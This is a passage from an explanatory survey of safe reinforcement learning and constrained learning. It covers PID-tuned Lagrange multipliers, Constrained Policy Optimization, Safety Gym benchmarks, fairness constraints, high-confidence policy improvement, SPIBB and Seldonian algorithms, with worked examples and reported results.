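| 9 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under the standard rule, λ reaches its correct value of 1 at step 5. But x is still above the limit then, so λ keeps rising, to 1.11, and pushes x below 0.5, which gives up reward unnecessarily. The multiplier overshoots because it is a running total of past violations, so it grows until the violation ends. Engineers call this integral control. A badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls, and Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in their training runs, where cost and penalty kept rising and falling in turn.

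Their remedy comes from the controllers that engineers use for heating systems and motors. A PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·(increase in J_c since the last step)).

Here I is the running total of J_c − d, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. The proportional term depends on the current violation, so it raises λ immediately when the cost is too high and removes the extra penalty as soon as the cost comes down. The damped columns use K_P = K_I = 1 and no derivative term. The peak of x is lower, and x approaches 0.5 without falling below it. However, x stays slightly above the limit throughout, so damping does not guarantee compliance.

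The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. With K_D = 1 as well, λ is already 0.5 at the first step, when x has just reached 0.5, and the peak drops to 0.72. The term responds only to increases, so it never slows a fall in cost.

Raising K in the standard rule can also stop the swings. Stooke and colleagues tried this on simulated robots and found that the oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but the agents earned much less reward. Noise in the cost estimates made the penalty jump between its extremes, so at many steps the agent could not work on its task. With a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady, and the agents earned high rewards with fewer violations over a wide range of settings.

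They also addressed the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times larger, so a controller tuned for the old scale reacts too weakly. They rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, which made training almost identical whether the rewards were ten times smaller or larger.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports less benefit from PID control. Even after a lot of tuning, the PID version did not do significantly better than an ordinary Lagrangian one. On one driving task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary method, and 19.9 for an agent with no constraint. The rival method reduced it to 0.2 and earned about 5% less reward than the unconstrained agent. The PID controller in that comparison had K_P = 0.1, weaker than the 0.25 and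 1 that Stooke and colleagues used in their main experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. At the least, PID control still needs tuning for each task.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the delay altogether with an algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). At each update, CPO searches for the nearby policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit. It calculates λ afresh as part of that search instead of carrying it over from the previous step.

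This requires predicting the cost of a policy that nobody has run yet. CPO does so with advantages. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to its current policy π_k, compared with following π_k from the start. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same thing for reward. The update picks the policy π that

- maximises the average of A(s, a),
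- subject to J_c(π_k) + (average of A_c(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,
- and subject to D(π, π_k) ≤ κ.

The averages use actions chosen by the new policy in states that the old one visited, but the new policy will also visit new states. If the robot starts taking a different aisle, records from the old aisle contain little information about the people in the new one. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the old records are still reasonably reliable. The region is defined by D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies choose their actions, and κ, a small number.

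Achiam and colleagues prove how wrong the prediction can be. If the algorithm solves the update exactly, then

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. So the theorem does not say that each policy will meet the limit, but only that it will not exceed it by more than a certain amount. That amount can be very large. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so for these values the bound says nothing. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would guarantee the limit exactly, but it allows only tiny steps when γ is close to 1, and they chose the looser one so that training would get anywhere.

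The working version of CPO approximates the costs and rewards with linear functions, checks each proposed step against the recorded data, and shortens the step if it violates the constraint on that data. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would satisfy it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

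In their tests, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A Lagrangian method with a learned λ usually brought the cost near the limit eventually, but with large swings. On the ant task, it kept the cost roughly within the limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with λ = 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could reduce the reward considerably.

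### Safety Gym

These results came from a handful of tasks. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a shared set of harder tasks for comparing algorithms. It has three simulated robots: Point, which slides on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box, with either some or many things to avoid, such as fragile vases and moving "gremlins". Together, these combinations make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random for every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

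An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact costs 1. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. They compared CPO with two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which both keep each new policy close to the last, and with versions of these two that use a Lagrange multiplier. They ran every algorithm with three random seeds per environment and divided the results by those of unconstrained PPO:

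| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

"Violation" counts only cost above the limit. If PPO's robots averaged a cost of 125 per episode, they would be 100 over the limit of 25, a violation of 0.026 would mean a cost of 27.6, and CPO's cost would be about 84. The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned much more than they did, largely by exceeding the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, which puts CPO last among the constrained methods here. Someone willing to accept a cost of 84 might reasonably rank them differently, but should have set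 a higher limit.

Returns also differed widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo. A robot that never learns to walk rarely hits anything, so a small violation with Doggo is poor evidence that it learned to move safely. Doggo did learn to walk under CPO, but its violation was 1.065, worse than under PPO, even though PPO ignored the costs.

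The result contradicted Achiam and colleagues, even though Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, which matter more in harder environments. They also left out the predictor of unsafe states that had served as CPO's safety margin, and they warn that they tuned all the algorithms by hand and may not have achieved the best performance from each. The results suggest that CPO's bound on each update gave little protection in practice, but they don't establish that a learned multiplier is always better than a trust-region constraint.

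The Lagrangian results also do not show safe exploration, if that means having no accidents. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the limit exactly throughout would still have included 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that agents of this kind, which neither learn a model of their surroundings nor store old experience, have to keep having accidents to learn about them. This is why the knowledge built into a shield or a safety layer from the start is hard to replace.

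### Later algorithms

Much of the work since then has addressed the errors that Safety Gym exposed. CPO's formula discounts future costs, whereas Safety Gym adds them up over 1,000 steps without discounting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, a 2024 paper, attributes "catastrophic errors" in the usual estimates to this kind of mismatch and proposes a method that estimates the undiscounted cost directly. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues object that the Lagrangian method acts after a violation, and they start penalising the policy before it reaches the limit. Their approach is similar to the derivative term of Stooke and colleagues.

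Another approach changes the trust region. In CPO, the region around the current policy contains safe and unsafe policies, and the algorithm uses estimates to tell them apart. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, redefine the distance between policies so that the region contains only safe ones. In theory, every policy during training then satisfies the constraint. In their experiments, rewards stayed competitive but violations only became less frequent, presumably because a real algorithm must still estimate costs from samples.

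In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) require each update only to make the policy somewhat safer than the last. Many other algorithms try to move directly from an unsafe policy to the nearest one within the limit, which is hard early in training, when the agent does not yet know where the boundary lies. SafeMPO first computes an improved choice of actions that is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, whether or not a neural network can represent it, and then trains the network to imitate it. The paper proves that a process of this type converges to the safe set, and even the simplest version of the method matched or beat highly tuned competitors. Because the proof concerns convergence, policies early in training may still exceed the limit. The network may also imitate the computed solution imperfectly.

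The trade-off in the Safety Gym table persists. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), who aim for no unsafe steps instead of 25 per episode, find in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods often either fail to get violations close to zero or become too cautious to do the task. Their algorithm requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the best possible cost reduction and uses any remaining freedom to increase the reward.

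Some of the trade-off between reward and safety comes from the task. If every quick route passes people, even a perfect algorithm will earn less reward under a stricter limit. The rest comes from the algorithm, and better algorithms can reduce it. Scores relative to unconstrained PPO do not separate the two, because nobody knows the best reward obtainable within the limit. If a constrained Doggo earns nothing while an unconstrained one moves around easily, the algorithm has probably failed to learn, but for most environments it is hard to say how much of the lost reward a better algorithm could recover.

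### Does a separate limit solve the problem or move it?

All these algorithms assume that costs should be kept separate from rewards. Ray and colleagues give several reasons for this besides the difficulty of choosing a penalty. Safety engineers already work this way, by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them. Safety requirements also tend to have a point beyond which further improvement has no practical use. A limit expresses this naturally, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for being more careful. Finally, a rule about what not to do can apply to other tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) cites later work by Roy and colleagues that also found constraints often easier to design than rewards, particularly for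 complicated tasks.

The critique, which Ray and colleagues set out themselves, comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. According to this critique, constrained learning moves the problem of specification from the reward function to the cost function. Reward functions that look right can produce bad behaviour because the designer forgot something, and it is just as easy to forget something in a cost function. If the warehouse robot has a cost for hitting people but none for parking in front of the fire exit, it may park there and still satisfy its constraint.

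Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods for learning what people want. Researchers can learn a cost function from human judgements in the same way as a reward function, as Safe RLHF later did for language models. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety requirements easier for agents to learn, transfer between tasks, and meet reliably.

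The reply shows that the two approaches are compatible, but it does not really answer the critique, and the fire exit is as much of a problem as before. The claims about learning and transfer are conjectures. The Safety Gym experiments do not test them, because their designers wrote the cost functions and knew exactly what counted as unsafe.

Separating the safety limit from the reward helps when a harm is on the list but the trade-off is wrong. A manager can discuss a limit of "one collision per 1,000 trips" with the people who work on the floor, and anyone can count collisions afterwards to see whether the robot complies. A penalty of 20 points can't be checked this way. A limit therefore makes known harms easier to control, but the manager still depends just as much on having thought of every harm.

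### Limits on error rates between groups

The same mechanism works for models that predict instead of act. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict who will repay a loan, and wants it to treat two groups of applicants alike. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, consider two definitions of what that could mean:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group.
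- Equalized odds requires the same approval rate in every group among those who would repay, and also among those who would not.

If the groups repay at different rates, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. Both definitions constrain a difference between rates. The user decides which definition is appropriate and how large a difference to allow.

The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, available in the open-source package Fairlearn, treats training as a game between a player who picks classifiers and a player who sets the multipliers. In each round,

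1. the multiplier player raises the weight on constraints that the classifiers have been violating;
2. a formula turns these weights into a new cost for each possible decision on each past applicant;
3. any ordinary learning algorithm that accepts such costs trains a new classifier.

For demographic parity, the penalty for approving a member of group a goes up by λ_a/p_a − Σλ, where p_a is the group's share of the data and the sum runs over all groups. A multiplier is negative if the group's approval rate is too low. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the classifier approves too few people from B, so that λ_B = −0.04 and λ_A = 0. The penalty for approving someone then falls by 0.16 for group B and rises by 0.04 for group A, where a wrong prediction normally has a penalty of 1. If the classifier can see which group an applicant belongs to, it should now approve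 people from B whose chance of repaying is above 42% and people from A whose chance is above 52%, instead of using 50% for both. If the gap persists, the multipliers move further in the next round.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the system picks one at random for each decision. The mixture is needed because the best response to a single penalty can fall entirely on one side of the limit or the other, while averaging over many rounds reaches the point between them. The warehouse robot needed a mixture of routes for the same reason. A bank may not want to tell a rejected applicant that another random draw would have approved her, so Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of multipliers and returns one classifier. That classifier is somewhat less accurate or modestly violates the limit, and the method is practical only with few groups.

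The experiments tested the method on four sets of records: incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. It generally matched or beat the older methods in the comparison. Most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data on occupations, where error rose the most. In later experiments with Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn, used as a baseline, sometimes broke the limit on new data.

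### From training data to new data

That can happen because the algorithm has access only to the training data. In another toolkit's version, the user enters a value for the allowed violation. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, the gap between two groups will be at most twice that value, because one group's rate may be above the overall rate by that amount and the other's below it by the same amount. But the algorithm can control this gap only among people in the training records, while the bank cares about the people who apply next year.

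The two gaps differ partly by chance. When a constraint reduces accuracy, training pushes the model right up to the limit, because stopping short would lose more accuracy. This leaves no margin on the training data, so any sampling error in the wrong direction puts the model's true value over the limit. The problem is worse for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most types of classifier, the excess on new data shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples in the group. A group with 100 past applicants can therefore exceed the limit by about ten times as much as one with 10,000, and the constraint is often meant to protect the smaller group.

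Overfitting is a second cause when the model is flexible. Such a model can fit the training records so closely that its error rates there are a poor guide to its error rates on new data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) deliberately used an oversized neural network to predict reoffending, with a fairness limit on the differences between groups. Even without any constraint, the network exceeded the limit by only 0.004 on the training data, so the multiplier had almost nothing to correct. On new data the excess was 0.046.

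Their remedy is to train the model on one part of the data and set the multipliers using another part, which the model does not learn from. λ then rises whenever the constraint fails on cases the model has not memorised. This leaves less room for overfitting, because a neural network may have millions of parameters with which to fit the quirks of a data set, but eight constraints require only about eight multipliers to be fitted to the second part. In the theoretical versions of the algorithm, the gap between how well the constraints hold on the second part and on new data depends on the number of constraints and examples, not on the complexity of the model.

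Cotter and colleagues compared this with using all the data for both purposes, averaging over 100 runs. The table shows by how much the models exceeded the worst of their limits, with negative numbers for models that had room to spare:

| Data | No constraint, new data | All data for both, training data | All data for both, new data | Divided data, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 0.300 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
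| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Incomes | 0.075 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Reoffending | 0.046 | −0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Constrained training helped in all four cases, and in three of them the models met their limits on the training data. When the same records served both purposes, none of the models met their limits on new data. Dividing the data reduced the violation substantially in three cases, and to below zero in one of them. It also raised the error rate in those three, for example from 17.3% to 19.9% for the communities, no doubt partly because the model had only half the records to learn from. Dividing the data made no real difference for the business records, which had 19 separate requirements.

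An agent that trains in a simulator is less likely to overfit in this way, because it gathers fresh experience for every update. But its cost estimates can still be too high or too low by chance. In Safety Gym, each estimate of Point's or Car's cost came from 30 episodes, and λ rose or fell based on that estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records is as exposed to overfitting as the bank's classifier.

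The figures in the last column are averages over 100 runs, so even for the communities some individual models may have broken the limit. A bank that trains one model needs to know whether that model meets the limit. Cotter and colleagues prove bounds that hold with a stated probability, but only for versions of the algorithm that need either an idealised optimiser or loss functions with a particularly convenient shape. The versions they ran have no such guarantee, and they always return a model, even when one of the groups has far too few records to tell whether the model meets the limit.

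## Requiring a new policy to perform no worse than the old one

An algorithm that may return no new model needs a fallback, which is often the policy already in use. A hospital or a website, for example, already has some way of making decisions, and people at least know its faults. The first practical algorithms with a stated confidence level replace the old policy only if the records show, with high confidence, that the new one is at least as good.

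Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, define safety in exactly these terms. The user chooses a performance level ρ₋ and a failure probability δ, and an algorithm is safe if

Pr( it returns a policy π with J(π) < ρ₋ ) ≤ δ.

J is the expected return, and ρ₋ is usually an estimate of the old policy's return. An algorithm that never changes the policy is safe by this definition, so the hard part is to find improvements and prove that they are real. Because testing the new policy could hurt people, the algorithm has to work from data that the old policy produced.

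### Estimating one policy from another's records

Suppose that at a junction, the warehouse robot's old policy takes route A with probability 0.8 and route B with probability 0.2. The engineers are considering a new policy that takes each with probability 0.5. The robot has to brake hard for somebody on 10% of trips along A and 30% of trips along B, so the expected costs are 0.1 and 0.3. A plain average over the old records is about 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, the old policy's cost. The new policy would use B more often, so each recorded trip along B should count for more when estimating the new policy's cost.

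Importance sampling does this by giving each recorded action a weight,

w(a) = π_new(a) / π_old(a).

Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. Out of 100 recorded trips, about 80 went along A and 20 along B, so the weighted average is

(80 × 0.625 × 0.1 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.3) / 100 = (5 + 15) / 100 = 0.2.

This is the new policy's expected cost, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3. The method works in general because the old probabilities cancel:

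E_old[w(a)c(a)] = Σ π_old(a) · (π_new(a)/π_old(a)) · c(a) = Σ π_new(a)c(a) = E_new[c(a)].

The engineers lose some precision because 20 trips now carry half the total weight. If each hard stop counts as 1, they need about 2.3 times as many old trips as new-policy trips for an equally precise estimate.

The cancellation also fails for any action that the old policy never takes. If the new policy sometimes uses a route C, the records contain nothing about C and the sum leaves it out. If the sum estimates a cost, this omission makes the new policy look safer than it is. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. A missing term can then only make the new policy look worse, which is the safer error for a safety check.

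### Why the weights explode

Most tasks involve many decisions. The probability of a whole trip is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the responses have the same probabilities under both policies. They cancel too, leaving

w(trip) = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

with one factor for each step t. Nobody needs a model of how people move around the warehouse, which is the method's great attraction.

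Multiplying the ratios across junctions makes the weights vary widely. Suppose the robot passes 20 such junctions on each trip. A typical trip under the old policy takes A 16 times and B four times, so its weight is 0.625¹⁶ × 2.5⁴, or about 0.02. Under the new policy, the most common split is ten of each. The old policy produces that split only about once in 500 trips, and each such trip has a weight of about 87. A trip that took B at every junction would have a weight of about 91 million. The weights still average 1, but their standard deviation is about 87, so even after 10,000 trips the average weight has a standard error of 0.87. Each extra junction multiplies the average squared weight by 1.56.

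Some of this variation is avoidable. A reward at step 5 cannot depend on a decision at step 12, so it needs only the first five factors. This per-step version is still correct on average and varies less. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh mostly use it in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*.

Ordinary confidence bounds work poorly when weighted returns can be extremely large. Thomas and colleagues tested several bounds on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with 20 decisions per attempt. Over 100,000 attempts, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but one could in principle have exceeded a billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

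Thomas and colleagues addressed this by capping the weighted returns. Replacing every value above c with c cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. A low cap discards evidence of good performance, while a high cap brings back the original problem. In this case the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154. To keep the calculation valid, they choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

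### High-confidence policy improvement

With a usable bound, the algorithm itself is short:

1. It puts a fifth of the recorded trips into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It searches for a candidate using only the training set. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that the test set will give, and among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return.
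3. It computes the candidate's lower bound on the test set, once.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the old policy stays.

The split matters because each test can wrongly approve a bad policy with probability δ. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two.

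With few records, the search tends to find a candidate that performs very well on the training set but fails the test, which is harmless but gives the user no improvement. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, απ + (1 − α)π_old. With α = 0.5, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 can have a new probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest. For the hill-climbing car, this reduced the recorded attempts needed from 900 to 400.

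Those figures are for the capped bound, which holds for any distribution of returns. The algorithm can also use Student's t, or a bootstrap, which resamples the records many times to see how much their average varies. Both rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call these versions "semi-safe". The bootstrap needed the least data and improved the car's policy after as few as 50 attempts. With δ = 0.05, every version, including the approximate ones, wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this task, well below the 5% allowed.

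### Choosing advertisements

The most realistic test was in digital marketing, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of it. Researchers at Adobe used data from the website of a Fortune 20 company to build a simulator of its visitors. On each visit, the policy receives ten numbers that describe the user and chooses between two groups of advertisements. A click gives a reward of 1, and a sequence covers up to ten visits by the same user.

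Measuring clicks per person rather than per visit can change which policy seems better. In an example from Theocharous and colleagues, one policy gets a click on half of its visits, but its users never come back. Another gets 6 clicks in 17 visits from four people. The second policy gets fewer clicks per visit (0.35 against 0.5) but three times as many per person.

Clicks are rare, so most records contain no reward. Choosing between the two groups at random gave 27 clicks per 10,000 visits. The company's starting policy in the simulation got 43.2, and a new policy from an ordinary learning algorithm got 49.6. Thomas then tested whether records from 100,000 simulated users, 90% of them served by the starting policy and 10% at random, could justify the switch. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 44.7, about 3% above the starting policy and enough to approve the new one. The true improvement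 was about 15%.

The earlier study of evaluation alone needed 2 million users to reach the same level of confidence. Its simulator represented a different company, with sequences of up to 20 visits and a true improvement of 12%. The longer sequences probably explain part of the difference, but Thomas had also refined the estimator by the later study. Either number is realistic for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a hospital ward would never see that many patients.

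When the complete algorithm searched for its own policies, the approximate version found improvements using records from only 1,000 users. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* reports that it approved no bad policy in the marketing domain. However, those results come from ten trials, and an algorithm that made a mistake in 5% of trials would make none in ten about 60% of the time. The experiments also used a simulator whose users never changed their habits, which is a condition of the guarantee.

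### Copying the old policy where records are thin

Because importance sampling compares whole sequences, the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to a result by Guo and colleagues cited in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). That paper's own method, SPIBB, works on individual decisions instead. It counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one, but is free to choose among the other actions.

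Suppose the old policy takes routes A, B and C from a junction with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and took them 120, 76 and 4 times in 200 recorded visits. With N = 10, C keeps its probability of 0.02, and the remaining 0.98 goes to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated return. C's estimated return may be the highest of the three only because the robot was lucky on those four visits.

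An ordinary algorithm would send every trip down C. Laroche and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets and trained a policy on each. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but fairly often it produced a catastrophic policy. This sometimes happened even with very large data sets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. SPIBB's policies beat the old one even in the worst 1% of runs, except in a few cases with a low threshold and only ten recorded sequences.

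A rival method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions did just as well on average. But like other fixed penalties, this one worked only in a narrow range, around 0.003. At 0.002 the method behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it stayed where data were plentiful instead of pursuing the goal. Even at the best setting, some runs on small data sets performed very poorly.

SPIBB has a theorem behind it as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by no more than

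ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ) − (estimated improvement),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V is the largest possible return. The shortfall grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how far ahead the policy plans, so long tasks are much less of a problem than with importance sampling. The numbers are still hopeless at practical thresholds. For the grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128, although no policy there can earn more than 1. The case for SPIBB at such thresholds rests on the experiments. In fact, a variant that may also take rare actions less often than the old policy has no such theorem, and it was usually both safer and better.

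In experiments on randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB changed too little when data were scarce. When the old policy was very good, SPIBB was the only method that stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, replacing exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the records contain. Ordinary training produced policies that performed worse on average than the old one, while SPIBB's performed better. With thresholds of 8 or more, SPIBB also outperformed the old policy in the worst tenth of runs.

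Copying requires knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and these probabilities are unknown if the old policy was a group of doctors or farmers. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the same records, prove that a guarantee still holds, and report little loss of performance. A more basic limitation is that copying the old policy also copies its mistakes. If human drivers took a blind corner too fast and the records contain few slower attempts, SPIBB's robot will also take it too fast.

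### Several objectives at once

So far, performance has been a single number. A user who cares about both speed and safety could use a weighted sum of the two, but then a large gain in one can hide a loss in the other. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the weights for the objectives to maximise, and separately requires that, with high probability, the new policy does no worse than the old one on any objective.

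They build on a softer form of SPIBB from Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. Instead of a cut-off, each state has a budget for change, and changing the probability of an action uses up more of it if the records say little about that action. Satija and colleagues add a condition for every state s and objective k,

Σ π(a | s) · A_k(s, a) ≥ 0,

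where the sum runs over the actions and A_k is the advantage over the old policy, estimated from the records. The new policy may therefore not give up any objective in any state, as far as the estimates can tell. They also adapted high-confidence policy improvement by testing every objective separately and dividing δ among the tests.

On 100 random grids with a goal to reach and pits to avoid, both methods did worse than the old policy on some objective in fewer than the allowed 10% of runs. An algorithm that only maximised the weighted sum failed often, however much data it had.

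They then used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One score gives 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if not. The other gives 10 points for each treatment that doctors had chosen fewer than ten times in similar situations, so lower is better for this score.

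| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximise survival, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Maximise survival, multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Without constraints, the survival policy seems far better than the doctors, but it uses twice as many rare treatments. Doctors usually give no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 patient states. The policy recommends them in 562 of those 722 states, and in more than half of the 562 it recommends large doses. Its survival score of 97.7 is also hard to believe, because it would mean that almost nobody died. All these scores are estimated from old records and are least reliable for treatments that rarely appear in them. Satija and colleagues warn that none of the policies is ready for use on patients.

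The equal-weights policy recommended vasopressors in only 93 of the 722 states. In this case the constraints added little, since maximising the equally weighted sum alone gave almost the same scores. But weights that work this well are rare, so a user cannot count on finding them.

The same thing happens when language models revise their own instructions. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) let a model edit a prompt for several categories of task and kept edits that raised the average score. In 13 of 30 runs, performance on at least one category fell markedly at some point while the average rose, and checking only the final prompt would have missed every case. When edits also had to keep each category close to its starting level, no such drop occurred in any of 30 runs.

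A policy that performs no worse than the old one may still be unsafe if the old one was. If the old robot hits someone on 5 trips in 1,000, its replacement may do the same, even if the manager's limit is lower. Satija and colleagues note that their method could instead enforce a fixed limit and return no solution if it cannot guarantee that the limit is met.

### A better score and a more dangerous policy

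High-confidence policy improvement and the original SPIBB do not protect a second objective. Suppose the old warehouse policy always takes the long way round and the new one always takes the shortcut through the packing area. If the penalty for a collision is 10 points, half the break-even penalty of 20, the new policy scores higher even though it hits people and the old one never does. Switching to the new policy is safe by the definition that opened this section. More data will not help, because it only raises the statistical confidence that the score has gone up.

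Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues argue in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) that the earlier methods are limited because the only undesirable behaviour they recognise is a decrease in the primary objective. This makes them unsuitable wherever improving the objective can also cause harm. The limitation led Thomas and colleagues to algorithms, which they call Seldonian, that let the user define the harm.

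## Seldonian algorithms: letting the user define unsafe behaviour

The user of a Seldonian algorithm defines harm and how much of it is acceptable, and the algorithm returns a model that exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. Thomas and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2017 preprint and published the full account in *Science* on 22 November 2019. They named it after Hari Seldon, who forecasts the future statistically in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey absolute laws, such as never harming a human, and they think these laws fail because they do not allow for probability. On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website for non-specialists, the researchers add that an algorithm required to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

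OpenAI released Safety Gym one day before the *Science* paper appeared. In both projects, a person chooses an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm trades this off against performance. But OpenAI wanted agents that respect limits while they train, whereas Thomas and colleagues offer a guarantee only about the model that training returns. Neither idea grew out of the other. Thomas and colleagues first submitted their paper in November 2016, a few months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and they trace it to their own work on high-confidence policy improvement. They also regard some safe exploration as a special case of their framework, because an algorithm that keeps a system out of dangerous states with high probability satisfies a constraint of the same form. One of their examples is a method for tuning controllers that Berkenkamp and colleagues developed independently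 at the same time.

### What the constraint promises

Designers of learning algorithms usually begin by stating what the model should achieve, which is the highest possible score f(θ). Thomas and colleagues begin with what the designer should achieve:

choose the algorithm a that maximises f(a), subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

Here f scores whole algorithms, for example by the average accuracy of the models they produce. Each of the n constraints pairs a measure of harm gᵢ with a failure probability δᵢ. Designers rarely find the best possible algorithm, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it meets the constraints and is designed to score well on f, even if it isn't optimal.

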